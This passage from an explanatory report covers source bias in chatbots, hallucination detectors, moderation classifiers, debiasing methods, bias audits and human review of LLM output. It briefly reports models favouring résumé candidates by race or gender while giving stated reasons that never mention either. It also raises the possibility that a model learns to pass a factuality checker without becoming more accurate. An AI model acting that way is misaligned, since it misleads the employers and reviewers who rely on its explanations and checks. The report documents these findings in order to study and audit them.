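Similarity scores measure whether a passage is about the question, not whether the retrieved passages together represent the different sides fairly. A model can summarise each passage accurately and still give a slanted answer if the selection is slanted.

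Forum AI, which tests chatbots on news and politics, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. On foreign policy, 35% of answers cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). ChatGPT did so 51% of the time. Citing a state outlet can be useful when a reader wants to know, for example, the Chinese government's position. But a chatbot is wrong to treat such an outlet as neutral, and the study found that the chatbots routinely relied on state outlets as reliable sources.

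The same study found that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and those from Grok mostly leaned right. The sources did not necessarily cause the leaning, because training can also produce one. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure alone gives little indication of how many answers were biased, because a single fault of any kind was enough to fail and nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error.

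In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, MIT researchers who study how chatbots answer voters told Hsu that it was too early to draw definite conclusions about systematic bias. They did think voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

Users can also narrow the sources a model draws on. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude to find well-regarded progressive groups and suggest how to vote strategically. Claude linked to voter guides and recommended the incumbent mayor. It did what the voter asked, but someone who saw only the recommendation would not know that the search had started with progressive groups.

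People with a stake in a chatbot's answer can also influence it. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study that found chatbots mostly cited news coverage, but explainers from news outlets and partisan sources made the strongest references. The study advised campaigns to publish more material on particular issues for chatbots to pick up. A campaign with more staff than its opponent can follow this advice more thoroughly.

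In medicine, the imbalance is often geographical. In a small test described in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, GPT-4o referred mainly to European and North American guidelines from 2022 and 2023. *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval* found that ChatGPT-4.0 tended to cite US medical institutions and pages written for patients, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 more often cited recent research. Even if experts judge all of these sources reliable, a doctor in a rural Kenyan clinic may receive advice that assumes scanners or drugs the clinic does not have.

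Retrieval can reduce bias when the bias comes from a missing fact. In tests by Salinas and colleagues, adding a car's market value to the prompt almost removed the racial gap in GPT-4's suggested offers. A search could supply such a value. Retrieval would do much less to correct unequal scoring of job applicants, because the prompts in the hiring tests already contained the whole application.

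## Automatic checks for false statements

Even when retrieval finds the right document, a model can misread it or add information that isn't in it, so some systems check an answer before the user relies on it. One kind of checker asks the model the same question several times and compares the answers. Another splits a long answer into claims and looks each one up. A third checks whether a supplied text supports the answer.

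### Asking again: SelfCheckGPT

A model tends to give the same answer repeatedly when it has learned a fact well, and different answers when it is guessing. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried on GPT-5 relied on this difference. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) built an earlier checker on the same idea. It needs only the model's text, so it works on models available only through an API.

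The program generates 20 more answers to the same prompt. For each sentence of the original answer, it then uses a language model to check whether each new answer supports that sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 of the 20 answers don't support a sentence, it scores 0.75.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers scored each method on how well it ranked false sentences above true ones. SelfCheckGPT scored 93, and the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 88. Random ranking scored 73 because most of the sentences were false.

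The method needs a lot of computing. Checking an eight-sentence passage takes 20 extra answers and 160 yes-or-no questions. Using four extra answers instead of 20 only slightly lowered the correlation between the program's scores and human scores for whole passages, from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, turned the comparison of answers into a single number. For a short question, the method has three steps:

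1. Ask the model the question ten times, with a temperature high enough for its answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread among different meanings.

Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can word the same answer in many ways, and a method that compared only the wording would count these variations as disagreement.

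The formula for the entropy is

SE = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the probability of each group, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up over all the groups. The full method estimates *p* from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version, which Farquhar and colleagues used for GPT-4, takes *p* as the share of the sampled answers in the group.

Suppose someone asks where a little-known painter was born. Eight answers say Leeds, one says York and one says Hull. The entropy is

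−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64

If the model names ten different towns, each group has a probability of 0.1 and the entropy is

−10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) = 2.30

The entropy of ten answers is highest when each names a different town and zero when all ten name the same one. A developer chooses a threshold between these two values and flags any answer whose entropy is above it.

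Farquhar and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across six open models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

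The grouping step can cause false alarms. The researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and one answer was 1998 while others were 1 October 1998. The program put the year and the full date in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

A biography needs extra steps, because a second version may describe the person's family where the first described their career. The program splits the biography into claims, writes six questions that each claim could answer, and has the model answer each question three times. It calculates the entropy for each question, with the original claim as a fourth answer, and averages the results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with short Wikipedia pages. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. The method was better at finding false claims than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be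 true, but it required 18 new answers per claim.

### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy measures only how much the model's answers disagree. If the model names the wrong town all ten times, the entropy is zero and the check misses the error. This can happen when the training text repeats a misconception or an outdated fact. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method only for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and they warn that it does not help with systematic ones.

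Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model makes consistently. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same wrong meaning. On errors that varied, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and questions. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing, which can happen because these errors look consistent while some right answers vary.

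Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checks based on repetition may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

A second model can help detect a model's errors because it often makes different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues used this difference to detect errors with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal signals. For errors that Qwen2.5 7B made consistently on science questions, a probe of its own signals had an AUROC of 0.825, while a probe of Llama 3.1 70B's signals as it processed the same answers had an AUROC of 0.874. The second probe needs only the text of the answer from the model being checked, so it might also work on closed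 models such as GPT-4, but the researchers tested only open ones.

### Checking each claim against a source: FActScore

Looking a claim up can expose an error however often the model repeats it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method for biographies:

1. Split the biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. For each fact, retrieve passages from Wikipedia.
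3. Give a language model the passages and the fact, and ask whether the fact is true or false.
4. Divide the number of supported facts by the total number of facts.

For example, a sentence that calls Harrison Ford an American actor born in 1943 contains three facts. Ford was born in 1942, so only two have support and the sentence scores 67%. Marking the whole sentence true or false would lose this detail. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

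Min and colleagues first had people do the checking, which cost about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58%. The best automatic checks came within two percentage points of the human score for each of the three systems tested.

That is good enough to rank models, but it is weak evidence that the checker judges individual facts correctly. If a checker approves ten false statements and rejects ten true ones, the errors cancel and the total is right. Even labelling ChatGPT's facts at random would give a score of 50%, only eight points from the human result. The version that judged individual facts best did not produce the most accurate totals, and most of its mistakes were approving unsupported facts.

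A model can also raise its score by declining to write about obscure people, because abstentions do not count. In a small human evaluation, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the lists of facts FActScore extracts from a text were complete but highly repetitive, so one error could count several times.

### SAFE and the cost of searching the web

FActScore can reject a true fact because it checks it against the wrong page. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions who directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not name the director, but the film's page does. A fact such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" also cannot be checked on its own, because it does not say which film.

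SAFE, a method from 2024, addresses both problems. It splits the answer into individual facts, rewrites each one to make sense alone, and drops those that are irrelevant to the question. A language model then writes up to five Google searches for each remaining fact, reads the results and decides whether they support it.

Zhao and colleagues compared SAFE and FActScore with their own method, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search only if Wikipedia does not support the fact. Three people with full internet access judged 786 facts from biographies, and their majority view served as the correct answer.

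| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

The times are for checking facts one after another, so running checks in parallel would shorten them. BAFE's own developers ran the test in which it led, but the result suggests that more searching is not always better. SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and irrelevant results could mislead the model that made the decision.

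SAFE scored much lower in a later test. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, ran it with GPT-4o mini on long answers about general and scientific subjects. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported sentences that a checker approves and the share of unsupported sentences that it flags. SAFE averaged 53.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, and needed about 94 searches per answer on the general subjects. This result is hard to compare with the earlier one because the tests covered different subjects and checked different units of text. The earlier test also measured plain agreement, which can be high when a checker approves nearly everything.

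Accuracy alone can be misleading. In one of Wang and colleagues' own experiments, a GPT-4o mini checker given ten search results per sentence judged 79% of sentences correctly but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones. About 80% of the sentences had support, so a program that approved every sentence would have been about as accurate. With twice as many search results, the checker caught only 11% of the unsupported sentences.

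A second round of searching on the uncertain parts helped much more, raising the share to 52%. The complete method, ElementCheck, saves money by checking simple sentences whole and using the closer check only for complex ones. With GPT-5.1, it caught 80% of unsupported sentences but wrongly flagged 33% of supported ones.

### Judging whether a text supports the answer

For a closed-domain task such as summarization, the checker receives the source text and the answer, and flags the answer if the text does not support it.

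Some checkers are small classifiers, trained on labelled pairs of texts, that estimate the probability that one text implies or contradicts the other. *VeriFastScore* (2025) mentions MiniCheck, a small model that classifies whole sentences without splitting them into claims. Other methods turn statements into questions. If a summary says that 300 people lost their jobs, the program generates the question "How many people lost their jobs?", looks for the answer in the source and compares it with the summary. A general model such as GPT-4 can also do the checking, as it did in SourceCheckup's tests of medical citations and in OpenAI's training loop to reduce invented details.

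In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the document says they took place, a support checker should flag the answer "Paris" as unsupported, even though it is true. A judge model with attestation bias might approve the answer because it matches the model's training data, and *HalluScan* (2026) warns that a judge model also tends to hallucinate.

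Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues tested how well such methods agree with people in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025). They call hallucination detection a "mirage" in the paper's subtitle. The table shows the results on five sets of human-labelled answers, mostly from conversations based on a supplied text. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
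| GPT-4 as judge | 0.74 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Combination of five methods | 0.72 | 0.42–0.96 |
| Q², which compares answers to questions | 0.68 | 0.54–0.82 |
| Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue | 0.67 | 0.49–0.83 |
| Knowledge-BERTScore, similarity of meaning | 0.65 | 0.43–0.83 |
| UniEval's consistency score | 0.50 | 0.36–0.65 |

GPT-4 did best on average and was the only method that stayed clearly above chance on every set. Its lead over the combination is too small to mean much, because the researchers used different measures for methods that give a verdict and methods that give a score.

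Critic did well on conversations like those in its training data but no better than chance on the others. UniEval's consistency score and Knowledge-BERTScore did reasonably well on two datasets only because they labelled every answer a hallucination and most of the answers in those datasets were hallucinated. An organisation that bought a checker because of one published score could therefore find it useless on its own documents.

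### Newer detectors

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors under the same conditions on 17 sets of tasks, from trivia to computer code. The detectors checked answers from four open models of the Llama and Qwen families. No type of detector was best in every case.

On question answering, semantic entropy with five samples had an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66, depending on the model. That is well below the 0.79 in the original study, which used ten samples, older models and different questions. A method that uses the token probabilities of a single answer takes much less computation and scored 0.67 to 0.76. SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled answers, scored 0.74 to 0.81.

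Outside users cannot run SAPLMA on GPT-4, because OpenAI does not give them access to the model's internal signals. Probes like SAPLMA also need labelled examples and can lose accuracy on new subjects. Summaries were hard for every method, and no detector scored above 0.70 on a set of news summaries. GPT-4o mini labelled which answers were hallucinated, so some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may be labelling errors.

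Some detectors work while the model is still writing. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes one for LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole answer over many steps instead of adding one token at a time. The detector caught 66% to 88% of wrong answers, depending on the questions, with a false-alarm rate of up to 30%. On the easiest set, its warnings typically came by step 8 of 128. Early warnings could save computing time, but the method relies partly on how LLaDA revises its text, so it would not transfer directly to models that write token by token.

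*Mycelium* (2026) cautions against comparing detectors' scores across tests, because the tests define hallucinations differently and label different units, such as whole answers or short phrases.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A checker's usefulness also depends on how common errors are. Suppose that 50 of a model's 1,000 statements are false, which is close to GPT-4o's error rate in biographies, and that a checker catches 80% of the false statements and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

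| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged statements (30%) are false. The checker wrongly flags a small share of true statements, but true statements are so much more common that these mistakes outnumber the errors it catches. A flagged statement is still about 25 times as likely to be false as an unflagged one (30% against 1.2%).

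The same checker's flags would be right far more often on GPT-4's biographies of little-known people, where 30% of the claims were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, it would flag 310, and 240 of those flags (77%) would be right. A company that tests a checker on difficult questions and then uses it on easy ones will therefore find that far more of the flags are false alarms than it expected.

The problem is worse with ElementCheck's results for GPT-5.1. If the model caught 80% of 50 false statements and wrongly flagged 33% of 950 true ones, only about 11% of its flags would be right. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) reports that many detectors based on a model's uncertainty flag too many statements, especially when errors are rare. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but lets more errors through.

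### What to do with a flagged statement

A system can block a flagged answer, rewrite it, decline to answer or pass it to a person. The best choice depends on the kind of checker, the length of the answer and the harm an error could do.

Blocking a whole answer because a checker flags one claim works badly for long answers. If the checker wrongly flags 10% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, an answer made up of 20 true claims has an 88% chance of getting at least one flag (1 − 0.9²⁰). Removing or rewriting only the flagged claim makes more sense, unless the rest of the answer depends on it.

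The model needs evidence to correct a flagged statement. A claim checker that found a contradicting source can give that source to the model. But high semantic entropy only indicates that the model is unsure, and if the model then rewrites the statement from memory, it may replace one guess with another. The system should also check the rewritten statement.

*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) describes a system that uses a claim checker while the model writes. The model could learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate. In a small human evaluation, however, the checker's verdicts matched people's judgments as well on the system's text as on text written without it, which suggests that the system did improve accuracy.

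Abstention suits short questions, because the response contains little of value besides the uncertain answer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends using semantic entropy as a safety gate in medicine and refusing to answer when the approved sources contain no evidence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a system could instead search for documents or warn the user when entropy is high.

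Passing a flag to a person makes sense when an error could do serious harm, but in the example above the reviewer would receive 95 false alarms along with 40 real errors. A second checker could reduce the false alarms. If it had the same accuracy as the first and made independent mistakes, it would keep about 42 of the 135 flags, and 32 of those would be right. It would also wrongly clear eight false statements that the first checker had caught, raising missed errors from 10 to 18. That may be acceptable for a film summary, but for drug doses a person should see all 135 flags.

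## Filters, prompts and audits against biased output

Fact-checking does little against bias, because a biased answer may make no false claim. Advice to pay one applicant less than another, for example, is neither true nor false. Organisations that use GPT-4 models therefore need other measures, from software that screens each answer to audits that compare thousands.

### How a moderation classifier works

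A moderation classifier is a separate model that labels text as allowed or disallowed. OpenAI offers one free through its API, and a developer can run it on the user's message, the model's answer or both. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation*, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as hate, harassment and violence. A higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in the category. The classifier also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category and one for the content as a whole.

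In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the classifier flags it only for violence. Developers can also set their own thresholds. A children's website might block anything above 0.3 in either category, while a film archive might ignore both scores.

OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block. The software might hide the answer, send it to a person or take action against the user's account. If the answer appears on screen as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after it is complete, when the user may already have read it.

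### What classifiers catch and miss

Classifiers are best at catching slurs and open hatred. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested OpenAI's service and four others with about five million queries. The table shows OpenAI's results on three sets of human-written text, each half hateful and half harmless.

| Test set | Type of hate speech | Harmless text flagged | Hateful text missed |
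|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Explicit, long comments | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| HateXplain | Explicit, short posts | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Implicit, such as stereotypes | 9.0% | 53.4% |

The service caught more than nine in ten hateful posts in HateXplain, but missed over half of the implicit hate speech. Such speech can demean a group without using a slur or naming the group, for example by linking people's worth to the melanin in their skin.

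These tests took place in 2024, before OpenAI released its current classifier that September. In OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the current classifier scores 0.95 for sexual content, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for threatening harassment. The score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful content the classifier catches, across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier would score 1. Because the score also depends on how common each category is in the test data, it only roughly shows which categories the classifier handles better.

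Filters from other companies can depend even more heavily on slurs. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) found in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* that up to 94% of the hateful messages in some datasets got past the automatic filter of Twitch, a live-streaming site. When the researchers added slurs to these messages, the filter removed every message.

A better classifier would still miss much of the bias in GPT-4's answers, because it scores each answer separately. Suppose Daniel and Laura, who have the same qualifications, each ask for help with a salary negotiation. Daniel gets a friendly letter that praises his experience and advises him to ask for $97,400. Laura gets the same letter with a figure of $95,000. Each letter is polite and acceptable on its own, so both should score close to zero in every category. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the bias lies in the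 difference between the letters.

Researchers have measured a gap close to the one in this example. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), language models recommended $2,408 more on average when the prompt said the candidate was male.

### Harmless text that classifiers flag

Classifiers can also create bias by blocking harmless text by or about minority groups. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) attributes this to skewed training data, in which words for these groups often appear in text labelled as harmful. Hartmann and colleagues examined sentences from HateXplain and found that 85% of those with a neutral term for a minority group were labelled "hate speech". A classifier trained on such examples can learn to treat the word "gay" or "Muslim" as evidence of hate.

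To test for this, Hartmann and colleagues swapped terms for minority groups with terms for majority groups and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Most minority terms raised the hate scores, although OpenAI's service seemed the least biased of the five. The researchers also read a sample of sentences that the dataset labeled harmless but the services had flagged. For OpenAI, 15% were neutral sentences that mentioned a group, 10% contained reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves, and 6% argued against hate speech. The researchers judged another 10% to be hateful, so some of the false alarms came from errors in the dataset.

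OpenAI's current classifier still has trouble telling reclaimed uses of slurs from derogatory ones. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested the classifier on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled the posts as reclaimed or derogatory. The classifier often gave reclaimed uses raised scores for hate and harassment, and it gave near-zero hate scores to many derogatory uses of a slur against women. Whether a raised score leads to a block depends on the threshold.

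Moderation filters make different kinds of false alarms for different groups. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) found that five moderation services wrongly flagged text related to identity more often than other text. The services were more likely to flag content about disability as self-harm or a health risk, and content about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. OpenAI's 2023 system card gives the example of a harmless love story that a classifier might label unsafe only because its characters are queer.

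OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem with artificial training examples. A template such as "[subject] is selfish" produces a hateful sentence when the subject is an ethnic group and a harmless one when it is an object such as a black blanket. According to OpenAI, adding 69,000 examples to an earlier version of the classifier raised its average score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The examples help the classifier learn that the word "black" is not by itself a sign of hate. But OpenAI doesn't mention any harmless sentences about people among the examples, so they may do less to stop the classifier from wrongly flagging a love story with queer characters.

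Switching to another supplier's filter can change which texts are blocked. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including OpenAI's classifier and GPT-4o, and found that the choice of system largely determined what was classified as hate speech.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also use classifiers to remove unwanted documents before pretraining. The filter OpenAI described for GPT-4 targeted erotic text, not bias. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used its moderation and other safety classifiers to remove harmful material, including hateful content. The company noted that filtering alone cannot address harms that depend on context.

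A filter can reduce the number of slurs and open insults a model learns from, but it can do little about a stereotype spread across millions of acceptable documents. If most stories about nurses call the nurse "she", for example, the filter would keep them because each story is acceptable on its own.

### Instructions not to discriminate

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. This requires changing only the prompt, so it can be used with any model, including those available only through an API.

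In their review of medical studies, Omar and colleagues found seven that tried to reduce bias, four by changing prompts and three by using algorithms that altered the model. Six of the seven reported smaller disparities. But the successful prompt studies used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The only prompt study that tested GPT-4 was the urgent care study mentioned earlier, and the review lists no reduction in bias for it.

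Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work in prompts like those an employer might use. They gave models real résumés for IT jobs, changed the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness.

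With simple prompts, the warnings nearly eliminated racial and gender gaps. The researchers then added a company name, a job location and a description of the company's culture. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gender gaps favoured women and were generally smaller.

The gaps depended on small details of the prompt. The racial gap disappeared when GPT-4o had to give brief reasons before deciding, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, so those passages do not explain the direction of the bias.

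The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's identity changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing the candidate's long experience and leadership. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing in part that most of the experience was in government and the military. A manager who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable.

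The prompts were still simpler than real hiring because most had no detailed job description, so the gaps may differ in size at a particular employer. But the experiment shows that a warning that works in a simple test can fail in a longer prompt.

### Removing names and other markers

An organisation can also delete names, pronouns and other signs of identity from the text before giving it to the model. This too works with any model, but indirect signs can remain.

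Karvonen and Marks tested one such marker by adding a line about a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. A correction aimed at race reduced the gap, which suggests that race was part of the cause, although a college can also signal prestige or location.

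An employer could delete the colleges as well, but would lose information that may matter for the job. In medicine, removing a patient's sex or age could make a diagnosis less accurate. Even where removal works, the organisation needs to keep the deleted details elsewhere to compare outcomes between groups.

### Changing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and gender at all. Their method changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

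1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and White people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a direction that corresponds to race in the model's activations.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation to the midpoint along this direction and leave the rest unchanged.

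The formula for the last step is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v is the original activation, u is the direction (with a length of 1) and b is the midpoint. Suppose that the averages are 5 for one group and 3 for the other, so b is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves down by 1.5, and one at 2.8 moves up by 1.2. Both end at 4, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart.

The researchers applied the correction to race and gender in every layer of four models. It cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1 point. The table shows two measures of possible side effects: the change in score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates each model accepted when given realistic prompts.

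| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Removing bias can explain at most part of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. With equal numbers in both groups, closing even a 12-point gap by raising only the lower group would increase overall acceptance by 6 points. The correction seems to have made this model more lenient in general.

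The method requires access to a model's activations. All four models have downloadable weights, so anyone with suitable computers can apply it to them. The researchers could test only prompt changes on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. A company that uses GPT-4o through the API has the same limitation, and only OpenAI could make the internal correction.

### How to audit a system for bias

An audit measures whether a remedy works in the system an organisation actually uses. Suppose a company has a GPT-4 model recommend applicants for interview and wants to know whether it treats men and women equally. The company runs a paired-prompt test with its usual prompt on male and female versions of 1,000 past applications, then compares the shares of men and women who get a "yes".

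An audit's findings can depend on which groups and cases it tests. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on emergency calls that differed only in how they described a person. The description's average effect on classification was 0.207 in calls without clear signs of a threat and 0.015 in the others. Religious appearance had more than twice the effect of race. The company should therefore include borderline applicants in its audit and consider groups beyond the most obvious ones.

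Suppose that the audit gives these results:

| | Female version: yes | Female version: no |
|---|---|---|
| Male version: yes | 380 | 50 |
| Male version: no | 30 | 540 |

The model gave different answers to 80 pairs. It favoured the man in 50 and the woman in 30, so the gap is

(50 − 30) / 1,000 = 2.0 percentage points

With *b* and *c* as the two counts and *n* as the number of pairs, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty, is

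√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(80 − 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.89 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. Random changes between repeated answers tend to add equally to both counts, so they widen the interval but should not create a gap.

The company should also set a limit on the gap before it sees the results. If the limit is 3 points, the true gap could exceed it even though the measured gap does not. With 4,000 applications and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 1.1 and 2.9 points. The company could then conclude that the model favours men, but by less than the limit.

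Arbabi and Kerschbaum compare models with each other and base the limit on how much the other models vary. An employer that did the same might accept a harmful gap because it was common. It would do better to consider the harm, which here is 20 more interviews for men than for women per 1,000 applications.

The company should repeat the audit whenever the model or the prompt changes. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) found that gender differences in ChatGPT's advice ranged from little or none to substantial, depending on the combination of model and prompt. When GPT-4o leaves the API, companies that still use it will need to audit its replacement. Filters also need repeat audits, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation classifier and warns that developers may have to adjust their thresholds.

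### When two definitions of fairness conflict

The audit above tests whether the same application gets the same answer for a man and a woman. A company can also compare the outcomes of its real applicants, but then it has to decide what should be equal. One option is demographic parity, where the model selects the same share of each group. Another is equalised odds, where the selection rate for qualified people is the same in every group, and the rate for unqualified people is also the same in every group.

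Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 60 are qualified in group A and 40 in group B. A model that selects exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equalised odds, but it selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B. To select 50 from each group, it would have to reject 10 qualified people in group A and accept 10 unqualified people in group B. A qualified applicant's chance of being selected would then be 83% in group A and 100% in group B.

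The conflict follows from the formula for the share of a group that a model selects:

selection rate = p × q + (1 − p) × r

Equalised odds requires a qualified person to have the same chance of selection in either group, and an unqualified person to have the same chance in either group. If the share of people who are qualified differs between the groups, their selection rates can then be equal only if qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to be selected, which means that qualifications make no difference to the decision.

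There are good arguments for both definitions. Equalised odds protects applicants who meet the job's requirements. But if "qualified" means having a degree that one group had less opportunity to earn, equalised odds preserves that disadvantage, while demographic parity would expose it. The choice depends partly on whether the company trusts its measure of qualification, and an audit of the model cannot settle that question.

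### What official guidance asks of organisations

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary generative AI profile that lists harmful bias among the technology's main risks. The profile suggests measuring performance across demographic groups, including quality of service and the allocation of resources. It also recommends testing with prompts that differ only in a person's demographic group, and field tests with the people affected. For decisions with countable outcomes, it lists demographic parity and equalised odds as possible measures and lets the organisation choose.

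New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the example with groups A and B, the ratio would be 40/60, or 0.67, even though the model selected exactly the qualified applicants. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

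## Human review and why reviewers miss errors

Many organisations rely on a person to catch the errors and biases that training, retrieval and automatic checks leave behind. How many the reviewer catches depends on how the organisation arranges the review and how much they already trust the model.

### How a review works

An organisation first has to decide which answers a person will review. Reviewing every answer is expensive, so it may have people check only a random sample, or only the answers an automatic checker has flagged. A reviewer who sees only flagged answers cannot correct the errors the checker missed. Similarly, if a model screens job applications and a manager reads only the ones it recommends, nobody reviews the applicants it wrongly rejected.

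The reviewer also needs a source to compare the output with. A reviewer checking a summary can look for each of its names and numbers in the original article, but without the article can judge only whether the summary sounds right.

Checking citations takes time. If a legal brief cites 30 cases, and it takes five minutes to open each one and read the relevant passage, a full check takes two and a half hours. A reviewer who gets the brief half an hour before the deadline can check only six cases.

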